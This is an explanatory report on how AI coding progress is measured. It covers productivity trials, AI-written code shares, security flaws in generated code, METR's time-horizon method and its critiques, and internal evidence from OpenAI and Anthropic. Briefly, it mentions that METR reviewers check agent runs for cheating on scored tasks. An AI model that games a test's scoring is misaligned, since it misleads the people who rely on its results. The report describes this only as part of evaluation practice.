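Even with complete information, there may be no single correct split, because new methods often work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. With the 2025 methods, it would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the year's progress was worth a tenfold increase in compute. The company used only three times as much, which leaves a factor of about 3.3 for better methods.

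Now suppose the company also tries its new methods with only the 2025 compute, and finds that the result matches what the old methods would achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Measured this way, the methods were worth a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of 4 for compute. Both calculations are right:

10 = 3 × 3.3 = 4 × 2.5.

The first counts the extra benefit of using the methods at a larger scale as a gain from methods, and the second counts it as a gain from compute. Davidson guesses that companies use the first. Ho and colleagues' formula cannot show the difference, because it assumes a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

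Compute also helps to produce the methods. Researchers have to test an idea by training models with it, and most ideas fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress in methods is proportional to

(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵.

If a company quadruples its research compute and keeps the same staff, progress in this model becomes 4⁰·⁴⁵ ≈ 1.9 times as fast. An outsider who looked only at the final training runs would attribute all of that speedup to better methods. The exponents are assumptions, but the outsider would make the same mistake in any model where progress depends on experiments.

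Companies have released only part of the data that would narrow the estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their levels. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing such figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how the company allocates its compute. To separate the effect of methods from that of scale, Anthropic would also have to publish how its new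 methods perform with the previous year's compute.

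## Use at scale and its measured effect on programmers' work

GitHub released Copilot to the general public in June 2022 for $10 a month, and it mostly suggested the next few lines of code. By late 2026 companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI coding tools, and many programmers spent part of their day directing agents. The tools' effect on programmers' work was much harder to measure. In randomised trials, programmers with AI took anywhere from 56% less time to 19% more than without it.

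### Users and spending

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, said in October 2023 that Copilot had more than a million paying users. In July 2025 it reported 20 million users, but that figure counted everyone who had ever used Copilot, including people on the free plan. In January 2026 it reported 4.7 million paying subscribers. None of these figures measures how much people used the tool.

In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and 51% of professional developers used them every day. More respondents distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). The respondents were volunteers who mostly came through the site, so they may not be typical of all programmers.

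Spending has grown faster than the number of users. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses spent $34.0 billion on AI coding in 2026, 7.7 times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex accounted for $24.0 billion of that, up from about $1 billion. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, based the estimate on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies and its own market analysis.

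Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean that more people use AI or get more from it, because agents use far more tokens than autocomplete does. In the SWE-agent experiments, for example, each resolved issue cost more than ten times as much with an agent as without one.

### How much code AI writes

Google and Microsoft, which both sell AI coding tools, have given figures for how much of their code AI writes. In June 2024 Google researchers put the share at 50%, counting the characters that programmers accepted from autocomplete as a share of all the characters they typed or accepted. Four months later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. He presumably used a different definition. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the share of his company's code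 at 20% to 30%. In February 2026 the finance chief of Google's parent company said that coding agents wrote about half of its code.

An autocomplete tool can supply most of the characters in a file by finishing names and repetitive lines, while the programmer still decides what the file should do. The share of code a tool writes therefore does not measure how much of the work it does.

Counts based on public code don't depend on a company's own definition of AI-written code, but they miss a lot of it. METR (2026) cites an estimate that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in early 2026. The estimate covers only one tool and can't include code that a programmer copied from a chatbot.

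Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. This doesn't mean they are eight times as productive, because agents may write longer code than people would, and programmers may ask for code they would not have bothered to write themselves. METR's *Notes* summarise Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies coding agents make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

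### The first trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, and gave 45 of them Copilot. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a 56% reduction. The small sample makes this estimate imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub.

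The task of writing a small web server suited a language model because public code contains many examples, and because the programmers started almost from scratch and only had to pass a set of tests.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR studied how AI affects ordinary work on large projects. They recruited 16 developers with an average of about five years' experience on their projects, many of which had over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 issues they planned to work on, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

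The developers took 19% longer to complete issues with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The developers used fewer than half of the AI's suggestions unchanged, and spent time reading and correcting the rest. They also often had little to gain from a model that lacked their detailed knowledge of the projects. Only about half had used Cursor before, so some of the slowdown may have come from learning a new tool.

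### What the 246 issues can show

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's data and found a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages the issues. The slowdown is 34% without a correction for a chance imbalance between the two groups of issues.

The method of averaging can change the result. Suppose AI doubles the time for one task from 1 hour to 2 and halves the time for another from 10 hours to 5. METR's main analysis used the logarithm of each time, which gives the doubling and the halving equal weight, so it would show no effect. But the total falls from 11 hours to 7, a saving of 36%. Lijo prefers comparing totals because that answers the question a manager would ask. On METR's data, unlike in this example, comparing totals makes AI look worse than the logarithmic analysis does.

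How often AI helped is much less certain. Lijo calculates that it could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. The range is so wide because developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Suppose two issues took 1 and 3 hours with AI, while two similar ones took 2 and 4 hours without it. AI saved an average of one hour per issue, but it may have helped with both issues or only one. Without AI, the 1-hour issue might have taken 2 hours and the 3-hour issue 4, in which case AI sped up both. Or they might have taken 4 and 2 hours, in which case it sped up only the first.

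AI may therefore have been useful for many of the issues even though it slowed developers down on average. A developer who could recognise those issues in advance might save time overall.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

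By then some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another didn't complete any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

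Such choices can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. A trial of all ten would show a time saving of 25%. If the developer submitted only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the trial would show no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and calls them very weak evidence of how much AI helped. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further and says that newer models do speed developers up materially. That seems likely, but the claim rests partly on developers' own reports, which the first trial showed can be badly wrong.

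### Two models on one task

One way to avoid this problem is to let every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

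No participant had to give up AI, and none could withhold a task, so the pilot avoids the main problems of the previous trial. But it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also used only one task, which suited agents unusually well because an agent can time each version of the script and keep the fastest. An agent fixing a billing service has no similar measurement to guide it.

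### Why the results differ

Better models alone can't explain the pattern, because Peng and colleagues found the largest saving with the oldest tool. The people and tasks must have mattered a great deal. A freelancer writing a new web server has more to gain than someone fixing a project they have known for five years. The standard for finished work also differed. The web server only had to pass tests, while METR's developers had to produce code that their projects would accept. Maintainers reject many AI changes that pass the tests.

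The time spent on each task has also become harder to measure. When a developer works on one task while an agent runs on another, there is no obvious way to divide the developer's time between them. Such overlap was rare with autocomplete, but by late 2025 it was common enough to make METR's time records unreliable.

Checking can also use up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. If describing it to a model takes 5 minutes, waiting takes 5 and checking the result takes 10, the task takes 20 minutes even if the model makes no mistakes, so AI can make it at most three times as fast. Lijo gives an example from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that models could complete the tasks about 100 times as fast as experts. Including the time for an expert to review the work and redo what was wrong reduced the figure for GPT-5 to between 1.12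 and 1.39 times.

Finally, AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A programmer might use an agent to build a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand. If nobody would have spent a day on it, the programmer has gained a chart but hasn't saved a day of work. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. The 349 respondents reported a median increase in value of 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that increase, and the developers in its first trial had misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

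### Evidence from OpenAI

AI companies can see far more of this work than outside researchers can, but they also have a stake in the results. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices.

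These figures measure how much the agents ran. The company acknowledged that code and experiments are easy to count but hard to interpret. For example, researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had far more compute. A less direct sign is that fewer researchers asked colleagues for technical help. Several teams saw attendance fall at the sessions where they helped people fix experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

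OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November with more direct evidence. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of computing a day.

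Some of this improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine checks and 20% of difficult coding tasks. If checks make up 10% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 24%. If they make up 65%, it is 46%, although the agents are no better at either kind of task. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, but nobody outside the company can calculate how much that contributed.

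Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in TechRadar, reports that they had a 79% success rate on checks of training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests. Checking a training run means looking for known signs of trouble, whereas inference code has to be both correct and very fast on specialised hardware.

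In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI used an agent to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so errors by that agent could affect these results.

The Rundown AI also reports that researchers complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months in return for access to the best agents, though the choice was hypothetical.

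### Evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

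The index gives more weight to tasks that take people longer. It doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, and Claude's ratings of its own contribution could be wrong. Earlier in the year Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing.

Later in 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If so, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

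The result depends heavily on how one analyses the benchmarks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could also be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation less plausible.

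METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it could not run an experiment in which half of Anthropic worked without AI. METR also said much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published assessment had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement.

The figure of 1.9 is an estimate of how much faster research goes, not how much faster programmers work. Research also involves running experiments and deciding what to try, both of which take time. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instant, the researcher would be only twice as fast. The pace of research can also rise because of ideas rather than code.

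### Defects in AI-written code

Programmers who finish sooner may leave more mistakes in their code. The first well-known test of Copilot's security was *Asleep at the Keyboard?* by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021). They gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a known kind of vulnerability. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. They chose situations where mistakes were likely, so the figure does not apply to code in general. It also does not show that Copilot was worse than a person, because they did not test human programmers on the same tasks.

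Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws in code, ran a similar test four years later. It tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and found a security flaw in 45% of the code, according to its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. The rate varied widely by type of flaw. In about a fifth of cases, models failed to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The failure rate was 86% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in other visitors' browsers. The overall rate therefore depends on the choice of tasks, so comparing 45% with Copilot's 40% would not show a trend. Within Veracode's test, newer models wrote more working code, but their code was hardly any more secure.

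Neither test let a model explore a project or run its code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could do both on 200 requests for new features in real projects. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions both worked and were secure, so about five in six of the working solutions were vulnerable. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by picking requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code. Adding hints about possible vulnerabilities to the requests did not solve the problem.

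Data from ordinary projects show a similar trade-off between speed and quality. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters added code much faster at first, but this gain disappeared after about two months. Their static analysis warnings rose by about 30% and a measure of code complexity by about 41%, and both stayed higher. The projects chose to adopt Cursor, so they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

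Later models still make mistakes that ordinary tests miss, as the SWE-Proof experiments with Claude Opus 4.8 showed.

Some defects in AI-written code have reached published software. Researchers at Georgia Tech traced vulnerabilities in the public CVE register back to the changes that caused them and looked for marks left by AI tools. They found such marks for 6 entries from January 2026 and 35 from March. The register gains about 9,000 entries a month, so these are a tiny share, but many AI-written changes carry no mark, and a flaw can take years to be found.

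To decide whether a tool is worth using, a company has to weigh these defects against the time saved. Lijo proposes calculating the cost of a defect at which the two cancel out:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra defects per task.

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks, it saves 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes for each extra defect. The tool is worthwhile if dealing with an escaped defect takes less than ten hours, so it may suit a temporary script but not a payment system. None of the productivity trials described above reports both the time saved and the number of extra defects.

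Better AI models may not reduce the number of defects that get through, because people can respond by checking less. In Lijo's model, suppose that finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. Checking then stops being worthwhile once fewer than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the drafts are faulty. Above that level, someone who always checks for the ideal length of time lets through the same 0.85% whether the AI model gets 2% or 20% of its drafts wrong, so the better AI model only saves checking time.

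Trusting a model too much can lead a reviewer to miss errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked business briefs for wrong figures. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs rather than none. The experiment did not involve people or code, but a programmer who reviews an agent's work also has to decide how much to check.

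## What the long-run measurements of code capability show

The productivity trials compare people with and without AI over a few weeks or months, so they can't track how models have changed since 2019. Benchmarks can't either, because they soon stop separating the best models. HumanEval did so after about three years and SWE-bench Verified after about eighteen months. METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. The same scale works for models that can do a few seconds of work and models that can do several days' worth.

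The resulting chart is one of the most widely shared in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often post it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, a claim that goes well beyond what METR measured.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Agents often seemed to have the skills for single steps but struggled to string many together, so METR expected task length to predict whether they would succeed.

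METR first times people on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are professionals with about five years' experience on average, who work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the version that METR introduced in January 2026, with about four human attempts at a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task.

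Each agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on tokens and time, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes people a time *t*, the model's chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

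GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two numbers determine the whole curve. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so (25/137)ᵝ = 1/4, which gives β ≈ 0.815. For an eight-hour task, which is 480 minutes,

*p*(480) = 1 / (1 + (480/137)⁰·⁸¹⁵) ≈ 1 / (1 + 2.78) ≈ 0.26.

GPT-5 should therefore complete about 26% of such tasks. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

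### What a success rate of 26% means

With four attempts at an eight-hour task, GPT-5's chance of at least one success would be between 26% and 70%. It would be 70% if the model had a 26% chance on every such task, and 26% if it always solved the same 26% of tasks and never solved the others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reports that across METR's data, a model's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent of one another.

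The curve also can't show why agents fail. Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, which would give it a half-life like a radioactive atom. With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 would complete only 9% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. The measured curve is flatter than this, and Ord later concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao shows that this doesn't follow, because the same curve would appear if the risk stayed constant within each task but some tasks were much riskier than others.

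To separate these explanations, researchers have to examine the individual steps of a task. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao asked the models for twice as many steps and scored only the steps that the long and short versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the long version each time, partly because the prompts for longer tasks contained longer lists. An agent may therefore fail at a long job even if it can do each step separately.

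The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project well, could do in two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time an agent works by itself.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision used a larger set of tasks and gave almost the same doubling time, 196 days for 2019 to 2025. The trend was sensitive to the choice of tasks, however (METR, 2026).

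Recent progress has been faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first eight months of 2025. By early 2026 it was about four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements for METR. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put the doubling time by then at about 3.6 months.

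A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2¹²ᐟᵈ in a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |

Small differences in doubling time therefore greatly affect forecasts. Tadepalli, who uses the trend to estimate how fast AI could take over research tasks, puts the doubling time at four to seven months.

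The horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. In the 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line. METR calculates each horizon without using the model's release date, so its method doesn't build in the exponential growth.

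### Tasks longer than a day

The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. METR (2026) pointed out that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Across the whole set, 29% of tasks lacked a usable measurement.

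A good estimate of a model's time horizon needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed too few. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Its horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a difference equal to over a year of progress even if horizons double every four months.

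In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for these are also estimates. If people consistently guess too high for long tasks, recent horizons are too long and the doubling time is too short. Measuring the times properly would mean paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each task.

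METR's record also has gaps. As of August 2026, METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it warns against treating its list as complete.

Cotra, who works at METR, questions whether "length" still has a clear meaning at this scale. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A day's work on a simple browser game is slightly easier to divide. A month's work on an online shop divides well, since one person can build the checkout while another builds the stock control. Very long projects may therefore consist mostly of tasks that each take a few weeks or less.

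If that were always true, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work could take on a project of any size, with some of them managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because it might take two months to divide a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole. The Fermat proof was an easy case, since agents could divide it into exact mathematical statements. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. METR already excludes tasks that split trivially. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

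### Uneven stretches of the scale

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 26 models by letting the relationship bend. The bent curve predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line. The two were close over most of the range, but the bent curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one.

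A model can cross this stretch with only a slight improvement. In the extreme case, where all the tasks in it are equally hard, a model just below their level would have a horizon of 2 minutes and one just above it a horizon of 30 minutes, a 15-fold increase, or nearly four doublings. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

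This affects comparisons with GPT-4 and other models whose horizons were a few minutes long. It matters less for models since GPT-5, whose 50% horizons are well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons. But the data contain so few long tasks that another uneven stretch could exist unnoticed above eight hours.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more general objection. A degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. METR's formula shows why this matters. It can be rewritten as

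ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β(ln *h* − ln *t*).

This equation represents a model's ability as the logarithm of its horizon, so if ability rises by the same amount every year, the horizon in hours grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues' capability scale could show the same progress as a straight line. A shorter doubling time is therefore evidence that progress is speeding up, provided the tasks are comparable, but exponential growth alone is not.

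### Work that calls for judgement

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR's first study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

For the November update, METR therefore added some open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of these evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

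Models are improving at work that is hard to check. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two such ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and the update includes only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

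METR's main tasks are the kind best suited to reinforcement learning, so some of the recent speedup may be specific to such work. The gap between passing SWE-bench Verified's tests and satisfying maintainers is a similar example on a much smaller scale.

### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that METR's chart gives a very misleading picture of real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed on tasks from their own staff. Naam used these data to calculate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six to nine hours. Naam also found that the gap had roughly tripled since June.

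The success rates that OpenAI published in November support the first part of this argument. They were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, fitted to these rates at the middle of each range, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted figure. It gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's on METR's tasks is about a work week, or roughly 18 times as long. The gap at 80% is larger.

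Naam responds to three objections in an addendum, including that Epoch AI's capability index may not be ideal for this comparison. Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on that index, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios. Horizons at 80% are especially sensitive to the method. Zhao mentions an analysis by Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

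Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little of Anthropic's data because the company has not published comparable figures. But a lead for Anthropic could not explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do worse at work than their own estimated horizons suggest. The objection is stronger against Naam's larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, because these compare each company's internal results with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the frontier as a whole.

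The third objection is that some of the tasks were impossible. If 15% of the tasks that staff hand to an agent can't be done, perhaps because the data don't exist or the idea doesn't work, the agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of them all. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to 88. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80%. METR tries to give its models only tasks that a skilled person can complete.

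Differences in how OpenAI and METR count the hours a task takes may explain more of the gap. An engineer who knows a system well might take 20 minutes to make a change that would take a new contractor several hours. If OpenAI's staff rate the change at 20 minutes and METR would rate it at several hours, the same agent has a much shorter horizon by OpenAI's count.

Naam's claim about slower growth is harder to judge. The same calculation with OpenAI's success rates for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so the horizon more than doubled by the autumn, with a doubling time of roughly five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These numbers are rough, because each curve has only two points and the mix of tasks changed over the year. But they suggest that agents at OpenAI have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.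 The second result matters more for deciding how much work to hand over without checking it.

### Trends on other measures

Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks and does not use the time people take to do tasks, so it avoids the problem of estimating that time for week-long tasks. It is one of several measures on which progress has accelerated. But Epoch AI notes that the three measures where it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately tried to improve their models and a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may be weaker in other subjects.

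The 1.9-fold speedup that METR estimated for Anthropic's models also comes from an index of this kind. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) identifies the index as AECI. According to Mowshowitz, the speedup is relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

METR's time horizons, by contrast, suggest that most of the speedup happened before October 2025. Going from a doubling every 196 days to one every 3.6 months (about 110 days) is a speedup of about 1.8 times, but measured from the 135 days that Greenblatt reported for 2025, it is only about 1.2 times. Both results can be true, because METR's main horizon trend follows the best public models from any company, while the figure of 1.9 covers only Anthropic. They also show how much an estimate of acceleration depends on the starting point.

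Another measure covers what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that this 50% horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The possible range is wider, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly everything in the test. Even 8 minutes would exceed the forecast for 2028. Many of the tasks are puzzles or mathematics, so the result reflects general ability more than coding.

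### Forecasts and outcomes

Some earlier forecasts were too high. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over a quarter of that. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress published in April 2025, the best models solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified by the end of August. According to a commenter in tdo's discussion, the best actual models had reached only about 75%. The record was still 80.9% in February 2026, so this part of the scenario was at least six months too early.

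Another commenter noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the scenario's curve showed four hours for the end of 2025. The commenter doubted that any model would be eight times better by then, and took this as strong evidence against the scenario's assumption that horizons would grow faster than exponentially. The evidence at that point did favour a steadier trend, but the doubling time then shortened from about 135 days to about 110.

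Cotra's January 2026 forecast of horizons at the end of that year was too low. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon when she made it, about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

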